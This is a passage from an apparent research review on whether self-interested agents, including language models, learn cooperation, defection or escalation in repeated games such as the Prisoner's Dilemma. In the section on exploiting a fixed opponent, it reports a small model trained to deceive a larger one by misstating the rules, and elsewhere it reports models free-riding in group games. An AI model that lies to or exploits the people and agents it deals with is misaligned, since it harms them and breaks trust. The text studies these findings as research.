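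Other opponents can drive exploiters out altogether. Adami and Hintze examined a related strategy that holds any opponent's average score to 2. It averages 2.45 against win-stay, lose-shift, so it outscores that strategy whenever they meet. But two players using win-stay, lose-shift average 3 against each other. Since both types average 2 against an exploiter, win-stay, lose-shift scores higher overall and takes over even if exploiters start out as 90 per cent of the population. When Adami and Hintze let strategies mutate in a simulated population of 1,024 players, the exploiting strategy evolved into a cooperative one.

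An exploiter could avoid this if it recognised its own kind, cooperated with them and exploited everyone else. Adami and Hintze calculated that such a strategy would beat always-defect once it made up more than a fifth of the population. They expect the advantage to be short-lived because opponents would evolve ways around the recognition. The Southampton programs did not face that problem because their opponents could not change during the tournament.

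Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked which strategies of this family do succeed in populations. They found that the winners are generous: these strategies fix the relationship around mutual cooperation instead of mutual defection. With the standard payoffs, a generous player ensures that

3 − own payoff = k × (3 − other's payoff).

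If k is 1.5 and the other player's defections lower that player's average to 2.5, the generous player gets 2.25. It punishes the defector, but so mildly that it scores lower than the defector does. When two generous players meet, both get 3.

Generous strategies resist replacement only up to a certain level of generosity. Stewart and Plotkin proved, for a version of the game with slightly different payoffs and weak selection, that selection cannot favour any replacement for a generous strategy in a population of N players as long as k, its level of generosity, is at most (2N − 1)/(N + 1). The limit is 1.97 for 100 players. For two players it is 1, which rules out generosity, because lowering the only rival's score helps as much as raising one's own. Extortion can succeed in very small populations for the same reason. In larger populations where strategies could mutate freely, the population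 spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as expected by chance.

The success of extortion depends on who plays whom, as well as on the size of the population. According to *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), extortion has much better prospects if the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes living inside it, because extortioners then never have to play each other. The case against extortion is therefore much weaker where one group always deals with another than where agents regularly meet their own kind.

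### Language models as players

People wrote the strategies used in Axelrod's tournaments. Researchers have since run similar tournaments with already-trained language models, without training them further on the game. When a population of these models "evolves", only the number of copies of each model changes, so the results cannot show whether playing against others would make a model more restrained.

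*Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that three early language models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, cooperated more than people do in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a tournament against 240 classical strategies and found that they matched, and sometimes outperformed, the best of them.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments, most of which began with two copies each of ten classical strategies, a Google model and an OpenAI model. After each of the five phases, successful players gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them. They set the chance that a game would end after any given round at 10, 25 or 75 per cent, and the models knew which. The models made almost 32,000 moves and gave a written reason for each.

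The 75 per cent condition helps to separate two sources of restraint. With a 25 per cent chance of another round, the game falls well below the 50 per cent at which even grim trigger can deter defection. An agent that cooperates only for fear of retaliation should then stop. The table gives the share of moves on which each model cooperated:

| Chance that the game ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
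|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's restraint looks like deterrence, since it vanished when retaliation became unlikely. GPT-4o mini's restraint looks more like a habit or a preference, and it put the model at a disadvantage. In the 75 per cent tournament, GPT-4o mini died out by the third phase, while Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16. The other 8 survivors played a version of tit-for-tat that opens with a defection.

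In the longer games the two models fared about equally well. When each game had a 25 per cent chance of ending after each round, the number of copies of each model did not change. With a 10 per cent chance, GPT-4o mini finished with three copies and Gemini with two, but Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so a difference of one copy means little. Gemini retaliated more often than GPT-4o mini. In the 10 per cent condition, after cooperating while the other player defected, Gemini cooperated again 3 per cent of the time and GPT-4o mini 16 per cent. In a final tournament that added Claude 3 Haiku, Claude did so 63 per cent of the time. All three models cooperated on more than 92 per cent of their moves in that tournament, where they mostly met each other.

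Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models reasoned about the length of the game and chose their moves accordingly. In a sample of written reasons from the 75 per cent condition, 146 of Gemini's 148 mentioned the time horizon, compared with 3 of GPT-4o mini's 10. They doubt that memorised game theory could explain the results, because the models faced unfamiliar mixes of opponents. But textbooks recommend defecting when another round is unlikely, so Gemini's switch may come partly from recall.

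### Strategies written by language models

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked models to write a complete strategy in advance instead of choosing one move at a time. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three styles of prompt, and GPT-4o turned them all into code. The cooperative and neutral strategies mostly resembled tit-for-tat. Groups of 12 players then used these strategies in games of 1,000 rounds. After each set of games, a copy of one player replaced a player picked at random, and higher scorers were more likely to be copied. This continued until all 12 players had the same type of strategy.

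If scores made no difference, aggressive players would take over in a third of runs when they started as 4 of the 12 players, and in two thirds when they started as 8. Willis and colleagues ran each condition 100 times. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per condition. The table shows how often aggressive players took over, first with a plain prompt and then after the model had criticised and revised its own strategies.

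| Model | Plain prompt, 4 of 12 aggressive | Plain prompt, 8 of 12 aggressive | After revision, 4 of 12 aggressive | After revision, 8 of 12 aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 66% | 19% | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 36% | 16% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 12% | 23% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 21% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 36% | 27% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 22% | 4% | 28% |

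Aggressive strategies did worse than chance in every cell, though sometimes only just. Among GPT-4o's plain-prompt strategies, this was because an aggressive strategy beat a cooperative one by an average of 2.09 points per round to 1.55, but two cooperative strategies got 3.00 each from playing each other and two aggressive ones only 1.81. Extortion fails in populations for much the same reason. The starting point matters because aggression earns more than cooperation against an aggressive opponent (1.81 compared with 1.55), so it is stable once it is common enough. In a large population of only these two types, that would take a share of about 78 per cent.

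Revision usually helped the aggressive strategies by making them less aggressive. GPT-4o's revised aggressive strategies cooperated more and averaged 2.57 against cooperative opponents. A takeover by aggressive players is therefore milder in the right-hand half of the table than in the left. Random errors in the moves generally made aggressive takeovers more common.

Zúñiga Bolívar also tried a third prompt, which disguised the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation. When all three attitudes started equal, cooperative strategies won most often in ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral strategies won most often in the other two. He attributes the differences between models partly to the companies that built them. However, each of the newer models coded its own strategies, so an apparent difference in attitude may be a difference in programming. He also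 generated only one set of strategies per model, and running 500 simulations on the same set does not show how much a new set would differ.

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the model. When aggressive strategies started in the majority, the disguised version of the prompt cut their takeovers from 66 per cent to 35 per cent for GPT-4o. Willis and colleagues had to rewrite one scenario because Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for academics who could hide findings from a colleague, though it readily wrote one for commercial engineers. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) recommends testing for such effects and describes a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the payoffs stay the same while the persona, the instructions and the format of the agent's memory change.

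### Repetition compared with other mechanisms

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, including a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In single games, the newer models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, almost always defected. Only the older GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The models that defected included some that wrote out their reasoning and some that did not.

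Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in ways that allow selfish players to cooperate in equilibrium:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round, and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players change partners every round but see how the new partner behaved before. One version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
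- **Mediation:** players can let a third party move for them. It might cooperate if everyone has handed over the decision and defect otherwise.
- **Contracts:** players can agree on payments that depend on their moves. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, if a defector had to pay 2 points to a cooperator, cooperating would be the better move whatever the other player did.

The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. The table shows payoffs averaged over the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and applied 1,000 steps of the replicator equation, as if users kept switching to whichever model earned more.

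| Rules | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection removed the little cooperation in single games and made cooperation almost universal in repeated ones. This is good evidence that repetition can sustain restraint among self-interested agents, because repetition, unlike a contract, involves no binding commitment. The models mostly justified their decisions by their own payoff and by equilibrium play, which supports the same conclusion. But universal defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated games, and selection could not have favored models inclined to cooperate conditionally if the population had contained none.

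The low scores for reputation suggest that models handle retaliation better when they keep meeting the same opponent. Cooperation is harder still in large groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write selfish and public-spirited strategies for group dilemmas, and simulated 512 users who tended to copy whoever earned more. In one of the games, each player can put 1 point into a common pot, which is doubled and divided equally among the group. Players in this game reached on average 65 per cent of the possible welfare in groups of 4, but 4 per cent in groups of 64, where selfish strategies dominated. A contributor gets back half a point in a group of 4 but only 0.03 points in a group of 64. Players also saw only how many others had contributed, not who, so an agent in a group of 64 that stopped contributing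 to retaliate against one defector would also have punished the 62 other players.

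## The case for escalation from ordinary reinforcement learning

The players in these tournaments had fixed strategies or fixed weights. The case for escalation rests on experiments in which ordinary reinforcement learning trains agents against one another, each for its own reward. Most of these experiments use the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma or similar games, in which agents can defect but cannot escalate. The results are therefore better evidence that such agents fail to learn restraint than that they learn to raise the level of harm.

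### Zero-sum games

The argument is simplest for two-player zero-sum games such as Go and chess. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) points out that cooperation has no benefit in these games.

Repeating the game does not change this. Under the folk theorem, threats in a repeated game can sustain outcomes that give each player more than it could guarantee itself alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, if the most one player can guarantee itself is v, the most the other can guarantee itself is −v. These amounts sum to zero, as do the payoffs in every outcome, so no outcome gives both players more than they can already guarantee themselves. Mutual restraint therefore produces no joint gain for training to reward.

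An agent trained only on zero-sum games also never faces the choice on which deterrence depends, which is whether to accept a loss by retaliating in order to be left alone later. A retaliator in the Hawk-Dove game takes such a loss when it hurts its attacker. In a zero-sum game, whatever hurts the opponent helps the player by the same amount, so retaliation never involves a loss.

Developers now use self-play on language models as well. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, through self-play in competitive and cooperative games. Its performance rose by up to 28.7 per cent in games it had not trained on, and groups of agents that included it did better on mathematics and science questions. Because some of the games were cooperative, the model did not train on conflict alone. But only mixed-motive games test restraint, since players in a fully cooperative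 game share one goal and have no reason to exploit each other.

### The pull towards defection

Ordinary learners tend to defect in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma because defecting earns more in the current round. Suppose two agents each cooperate with probability p. In that round, cooperating earns an agent 3p on average, and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p, which is 1 + p more.

Cooperating can make up for this loss only through its effect on what the partner does later. Let k be the amount by which cooperating now, instead of defecting, raises the probability that the partner cooperates in the next round. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, k is 1. If the partner ignores the past, k is 0. The partner's cooperation is worth 3 points to an agent that also cooperates (3 instead of 0) and 4 points to one that defects (5 instead of 1), which averages 4 − p. With a discount factor of γ,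 cooperating pays if

γ × k × (4 − p) > 1 + p.

When p is 1/2 and γ is 0.96, this becomes 3.36k > 1.5, so k must be above about 0.45. The threshold is higher when the agents cooperate more:

| Probability that each agent cooperates | Immediate gain from defecting | Smallest k at which cooperating pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.64 |

Counting the rounds after the next one does not change these thresholds, as long as each agent responds only to the other's last move.

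A neural network with random initial weights is about equally likely to cooperate whatever its partner has just done, so k starts near zero. The first updates therefore make both agents defect more, whatever happened in the previous round. Reciprocity could stop this, but it is hard to start. An agent that rewards its partner's cooperation gives up 1 + p points and recovers them only if the partner already reciprocates, so neither agent gains by reciprocating first.

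### Early experiments

The early evidence was more mixed than this calculation suggests. *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996) tested several kinds of Q-learner. All of them learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, a partner with the largest possible k. They had more trouble against another Q-learner, which kept changing and was not programmed to cooperate. The learners that did best used a longer history, stored their scores in a table instead of a neural network, and explored for longer.

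Waltman and Kaymak (2006), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning*, report that their learners without memory invariably ended up always defecting. Those learners did not know what their partner had done in the previous round, so they could neither retaliate nor reciprocate. Piche and colleagues cite the study as evidence that small networks trained in the ordinary way tend to end up always defecting.

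Waltman and Kaymak proved that even learners without memory can end up cooperating, depending on how they explore. In their model, an agent's score for each move is the payoff that move brought last time. If both agents are cooperating, one experimental defection is enough to cause mutual defection. They return to cooperation only if both try it in the same round, because an agent that cooperates alone gets 0 and goes back to defecting.

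If agents experiment at a fixed, very low rate, two simultaneous experiments are much rarer than one, so the agents end up defecting whatever the payoffs. If they are instead less likely to try a move the further its score falls below the other move's, they end up cooperating when the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection is more than twice the loss from cooperating with a defector rather than defecting too. The standard payoffs lie exactly on this boundary, since the gain is 3 − 1 = 2 and the loss is 1 − 0 = 1, and there the agents cooperate about a third of the time. Neither agent can respond to what the other did, so this cooperation is not deterrence.

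### Attacks over scarce resources

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) came closer to studying escalation, because its agents could attack each other. In the game Gathering, two agents move around a grid and collect apples, which are worth 1 point each and grow back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a set time. Firing earns no points, but the agent that fired has all the apples to itself while the other is out.

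The agents used deep Q-learning, which stores the scores in a neural network, and each treated the other as part of its surroundings. After 40 million steps of training, they fired often if apples grew back slowly or if a hit removed the rival for a long time. They fired less if apples were plentiful and removal was brief. When the rate of firing changed during training, it almost always went up.

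More patient agents were also more aggressive. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, patience supports cooperation because the punishment for defecting comes later. In Gathering, the benefit of attacking comes later, once the rival is gone, so an agent that values future rewards has more reason to attack. The exception was a grid with so many apples that one agent could not collect them all. Even patient agents gained nothing there by removing a rival, and they did not learn to attack.

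Larger neural networks made the agents more aggressive too. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples. In their other game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey animal and earn more if both are nearby when one catches it. Hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone, and larger networks made these agents more cooperative. In both games, larger networks favoured the behaviour that was harder to learn.

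When two aggressive agents met in Gathering, they typically took turns removing each other. Retaliation could explain this pattern, but so could greed, since each successful attack gives the attacker some time alone with the apples. Leibo and colleagues measured how often agents fired, which does not distinguish a first strike from a response to one. Their results show that ordinary learners can discover attack without any reward for it and that scarcity encourages it, but not whether being attacked makes an agent more aggressive. Researchers still use the game. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* tests strategies written by language models in a version where apples and removed players both return after 25 steps.

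### Language models trained against themselves

Language models do not start out like random networks. They have learned from human writing, which is full of reciprocity, and their developers have usually trained them further to be helpful. A model might therefore begin with a k high enough to make cooperation pay. Piche and colleagues tested whether such a start protects cooperation by training small open models from four model series: Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. The models had between 4 and 8 billion parameters and played three games:

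- The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma had the standard payoffs, but the instructions did not name the game and called the moves A and B, so that the models could not simply rely on what they had read about it.
- In Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls. An item is worth either 1 or 10 points to an agent, and the two agents value at least one kind of item differently. Both know all the values. Each agent says how many of each item it wants, and if they ask for more than there is, each gets a share in proportion to its request.
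- Trust-and-Split uses the same rule to divide ten coins, but the agents first exchange messages. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. After the agents make their requests, the game reveals both hands and both requests.

In Trust-and-Split, the total payoff is highest, at 100 points, when the agent with the winning hand gets all ten coins. If both agents ask for all ten, each gets five, so the agent with the losing hand gains 5 points and the other loses 50. A generous agent asks for all the coins when it has the winning hand and none when it does not. A greedy agent always asks for all of them. The table shows the average payoffs per round if each agent has the winning hand half the time, with A's payoff first in each cell.

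| | B is generous | B is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **A is generous** | 50, 50 | 25, 52.5 |
| **A is greedy** | 52.5, 25 | 27.5, 27.5 |

This is another Prisoner's Dilemma, but the temptation to defect is much weaker relative to the gains from cooperation. An agent with the losing hand gives up 5 points by being generous. In the next round it has an even chance of holding the winning hand, when its partner's generosity would be worth 50 points. With the discount factor of 0.96 that Piche and colleagues used, generosity is worthwhile if 0.96 × k × 25 > 5, so k only has to exceed about 0.21.

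The models learned by self-play, using a policy-gradient method called multi-agent GRPO. Two copies of the same model played several ten-round games with the same random events, such as the hands in Trust-and-Split. The algorithm compared the rewards that followed an agent's moves with the average in the other games, counting only that agent's own rewards.

All the models became greedy in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, their average rewards started above the level of mutual defection and drifted down to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models earned more than greedy play would for a while before they became greedy, while Llama and Gemma started with low rewards and moved straight to greedy play. In Split No-Comm, the agents learned to ask for as much as possible of every item, even those that the other agent valued more. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other honestly which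 hand they had but still asked for all the coins.

The reward caused this, since the same algorithm taught the Qwen 2.5 model to cooperate when each agent received the sum of both agents' rewards. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained on the sum averaged 49.9 points per round with each other, almost the maximum of 50. Agents trained on their own reward averaged 27.5, the payoff for mutual greed. But the shared reward did not teach agents to protect themselves. Against agents trained on their own reward, they averaged 17.5 points, while their opponents averaged 50.6.

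The collapse persisted when Piche and colleagues changed either of two features of the training. The games had always lasted ten rounds, which could encourage defection towards the end, but varying the length at random made no difference. The agents had also played only against their latest version. Mixing in older versions did not help by itself, and agents trained that way still averaged 1.0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and about 29 in Trust-and-Split. As a remedy, Piche and colleagues propose Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping that changes the learning rule.

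These results cover small models in two-player games, and they concern defection rather than escalation, because none of the three games lets an agent raise the level of harm. Still, they are evidence against the hope that a model's cooperative habits will survive training for individual reward. In Trust-and-Split, generosity would have been worthwhile if the other player had even a fairly weak tendency to return it, but the models became greedy anyway.

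### Learning to exploit a fixed opponent

Piche and colleagues also trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, in Trust-and-Split. They set GPT-OSS-120B to low reasoning effort and did not train it. The smaller model did poorly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit the larger one. From then on, its reward kept rising while GPT-OSS-120B's fell.

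It exploited GPT-OSS-120B partly by misstating the rules. If it had scissors and GPT-OSS-120B had rock, for instance, it might claim that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that GPT-OSS-120B should ask for less. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims. In one example, it reasoned about the arithmetic but not about whether the other agent might be deceiving it. A single training run against GPT-5 nano, also at low reasoning effort, led to similar exploitation after about 150 steps.

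The agents trained by self-play had been honest about their hands. Lying to a partner that asks for all the coins regardless would have gained them little, whereas GPT-OSS-120B could be persuaded to ask for less. The learner's behavior therefore depended on which tactics worked against its opponent. More reasoning might have protected GPT-OSS-120B, and an opponent that was also learning might have learned to disregard the claims.

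### Free-riding by reasoning models

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem before answering, largely with reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics. If training for individual reward erodes cooperation, these models might show some of the effect even though they did not train on social dilemmas. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared finished models in a 15-round game with seven players. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and could put some into a common pot, which grew by 60 per cent before the players divided it equally. If all seven shared one pot, a player got back only 0.23 tokens for each token they put in.

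In each round, the players also chose between a group without sanctions and one in which they could spend tokens to reward or punish others. Each token spent either gave another player 1 token or took away 3. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues counted a player as a free rider in a round if it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Share of free riders |
|---|---|---|
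| **Reasoning models** | | |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| **Other models** | | |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |

The reasoning models contributed less on average, and all the free riders were among them. Models whose cooperation declined over time mentioned Nash equilibrium and free-riding in their stated reasons more often than those whose cooperation grew.

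This is only a rather loose correlation. The models differ in much more than whether they reason, and o3-mini had no free riders at medium effort. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from one run each. Models that did not write out their reasoning also defected in Tewolde and colleagues' single games, so the ability to recognise the selfish move may matter more than reasoning itself.

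The free-riding did not come with much retaliation either. People gave 1.66 punishments for every reward in the human experiment on which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues based their game, while none of the models gave more than 0.88.

### Q-learners that escape mutual defection

The main counter-result is a proof that self-interested learners can start out defecting and learn to cooperate. Economists had already found that Q-learning programs could learn to keep prices high. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) studied how such cooperation arises between two agents that remember the previous round and share one table of scores. They proved that, under certain conditions, the agents move from always defecting to Pavlov (win-stay, lose-shift).

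In the simplest case, without exploration, both agents start by defecting in every round, so only the score for defecting after mutual defection changes. It falls towards its true value, which is low. The score for cooperating after mutual defection started above that value and does not change, because neither agent tries the move. Once the score for defecting drops below the score for cooperating, both agents cooperate.

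The agents now alternate between cooperating and defecting, because they still defect after mutual cooperation. Each time they do, they get the low payoff for mutual defection, which lowers the score for defecting after mutual cooperation. Once that score drops below the score for cooperating, they keep cooperating. Bertrand and colleagues proved that the agents are also very likely to learn to cooperate if they explore a little.

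The first switch to cooperation is the crucial step. An agent that tried cooperating alone would get 0 and learn not to cooperate. Because the two agents share one table, they switch in the same round, which solves the problem Waltman and Kaymak identified, that both agents must try cooperation at once. Bertrand and colleagues call self-play the major limitation of their analysis, but add that learners in earlier simulations without a shared table still cooperated most of the time, although they kept switching between strategies.

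The proof also has several other conditions. The initial scores for cooperating must be higher than experience of mutual defection would justify, though not too high. The learning rate and the rate of exploration must be small. In the experiments, cooperation disappeared when the exploration rate reached 0.2. Finally, the discount factor must be above

(5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1

for the standard payoffs, and a discount factor is always below 1. An agent that defects once against a Pavlov player gains 2 points immediately. In the next round both defect, which costs it 2 points compared with continued cooperation, and after that both cooperate again. A loss that comes later never quite cancels an equal gain now, so Pavlov is too lenient to deter defection in the standard game. Bertrand and colleagues ran their experiments with a milder version, in which defecting against a cooperator gained only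 0.2 points and mutual cooperation beat mutual defection by 1.6. The discount factor then has to be above only 0.125, and they used 0.6.

The result extends to neural networks, within these limits. Bertrand and colleagues first trained deep Q-learners against an opponent that moved at random. This taught them to defect, as the calculation above predicts for a partner with a k of zero. The agents then trained against themselves with less and less exploration, and learned Pavlov after about 6,000 iterations.

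The proof does not cover policy-gradient agents, which Bertrand and colleagues leave to future work, and there are reasons to doubt that it would carry over. A policy-gradient agent draws its moves from a set of probabilities. It has no table of scores that can start out too high, so an untried move does not become more attractive just because the usual one scores worse than expected. Sharing weights does not make two such agents switch together, because each draws its moves separately. If both cooperate 10 per cent of the time, an agent averages 0.3 points when it cooperates and 1.4 when it defects. The algorithm then makes cooperation rarer, and the rarer it becomes, the more slowly it could recover.

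The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Piche and colleagues used a policy-gradient method and Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs under which Pavlov cannot deter defection. Their agents also shared weights during self-play, but this was not enough to sustain cooperation.

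## The case that the learning algorithm decides

Researchers who work on opponent shaping blame the collapse into defection on the learning rule. An ordinary update treats the other agent as fixed, so it leaves out the main benefit of reciprocity, which is that the other agent learns to cooperate. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) concludes from the first experiments that, with a suitable learning rule, agents that pursue only their own reward can reach the best joint outcome in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

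### Looking one step ahead

The first such rule was LOLA, from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* by Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017). Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers behind the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ the agents' expected total rewards. An ordinary learner computes the gradient ∇₁V₁, which gives the effect on its reward of a small change in each of its own numbers. It then takes a step of size δ in the direction that raises the reward:

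change in θ₁ = δ∇₁V₁.

A LOLA agent assumes that the other agent is about to take a step of this kind too, Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂. It maximises the reward it would get after that step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). Since the other agent's step depends on θ₁, the LOLA agent can influence it. For small steps the rule becomes

change in θ₁ = δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

In the added term, ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 gains or loses as agent 2's policy changes, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1's policy alters the direction of agent 2's learning. Their product favours changes to agent 1's policy that steer agent 2's learning towards policies that benefit agent 1.

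A small calculation shows why this leads to tit-for-tat. Foerster and colleagues used payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and 0 and −3 when only one player defects. A player therefore always gains 1 point by defecting and 2 points if the other cooperates. Let k again be the amount by which B's cooperation raises the probability that A cooperates in the next round. With a discount factor of 0.96, cooperating changes B's payoff by 0.96 × 2k − 1 = 1.92k − 1. If A ignores the past, k is 0 and B loses 1 point by cooperating. If A raises k to 0.1, B loses only 0.81, so B's next update moves it towards defection a little more slowly. An ordinary update for A leaves out this effect on B's learning, but LOLA's added term includes it, so k can grow. Once k passes 0.52, B gains by cooperating.

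In the experiment, each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, close to permanent defection, and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. Foerster and colleagues reported an 81 per cent probability of tit-for-tat play for LOLA agents and 20.8 per cent for naive ones. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, LOLA's figure fell to 66.4 per cent. *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of unexpected results by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), reports that the rediscovery of tit-for-tat surprised the researchers.

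Foerster and colleagues also paired the two kinds of learner. The table gives average payoffs per round, with the agent on the left first.

| | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| **LOLA agent** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

An agent does better with LOLA whichever rule the other uses, and a naive learner also gains when its partner switches to LOLA, though less than the partner does. The choice of learning rule is therefore not itself a Prisoner's Dilemma. A second-order version, which expects the other agent to use LOLA, scored only −1.17 against ordinary LOLA, so the extra foresight did not help. But all these rules were gradient-based, and Foerster and colleagues expected that other methods might exploit LOLA.

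### When both sides look ahead

According to Piche and colleagues, the computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of weights, which rules it out for language models. It also requires access to the other agent's weights, or an estimate of them. Foerster and colleagues tested such estimates in the Coin Game, where two agents collect red and blue coins on a grid. Taking any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, that agent loses 2 points. Naive learners took coins of either colour. With LOLA, about 80 per cent of the coins that agents took were their own colour, but this dropped to about 60 per cent when they had to infer the other's policy from its behaviour.

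LOLA also assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, which is false when both use LOLA. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, call the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. In one of their test games, two agents choose numbers x and y, and try to minimise losses of (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y. Each agent benefits from raising its own number, but a higher total adds to both losses. Naive learners stop when x + y = 1. LOLA agents push the total higher because each expects the other to back down. If each assumes that the other learns at a rate of 0.1, the formulas give a total of about 1.31. When x and y are equal, this raises each agent's loss from 0 to 0.41.

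This resembles escalation more closely than anything in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Willi and colleagues found something similar in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Agents using the original, approximate form of LOLA crashed, while those using an exact form swerved if they assumed that the other agent had a high enough learning rate. A small mathematical difference in the algorithm therefore determined whether the agents showed restraint or crashed.

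Willi and colleagues tried to remove the false assumption by training update rules that correctly predict each other. These rules often led to good joint outcomes but did not eliminate the arrogance. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, every method they compared ended in mutual defection when the assumed learning rate was low. This may be because the term LOLA adds is proportional to that rate, so it almost disappears when the rate is small.

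Algorithms that look only a few steps ahead can also be exploited. In *Best Response Shaping*, Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) tested POLA, a refinement of LOLA for neural networks, in the Coin Game against an opponent that searched for its best reply. The opponent earned more by sometimes defecting than it would have by always cooperating, so POLA's retaliation was too weak to deter it.

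### Advantage Alignment

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to shape an opponent that takes less computation than simulating updates to its weights. The method assumes that the opponent learns to maximise its own reward and chooses actions more often the more reward it expects from them. An agent can then influence the opponent by changing how much reward the opponent's actions bring.

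The method uses advantages. An agent's advantage in a round, A(t), is how much better the actions in that round turned out for it than its average in the same situation. An ordinary policy-gradient method makes an agent's action more likely if its own advantage was positive. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

credit = A₁(t) + βγ × [γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …] × A₂(t).

The bracket adds up agent 1's past advantages, with recent rounds counting most, and A₂(t) is the other agent's current advantage. The constant β sets the strength of the extra term, which favours actions that help the other agent if recent play has gone well for agent 1, and actions that hurt it if recent play has gone badly.

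Suppose two agents have so far cooperated at random half the time in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma. Their average payoff is 2.25, so mutual cooperation gives each an advantage of 0.75, and cooperating with a defector gives −2.25. Cooperating now costs an agent 0.75 relative to its average and gives the other 1.75. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the average credit works out as follows:

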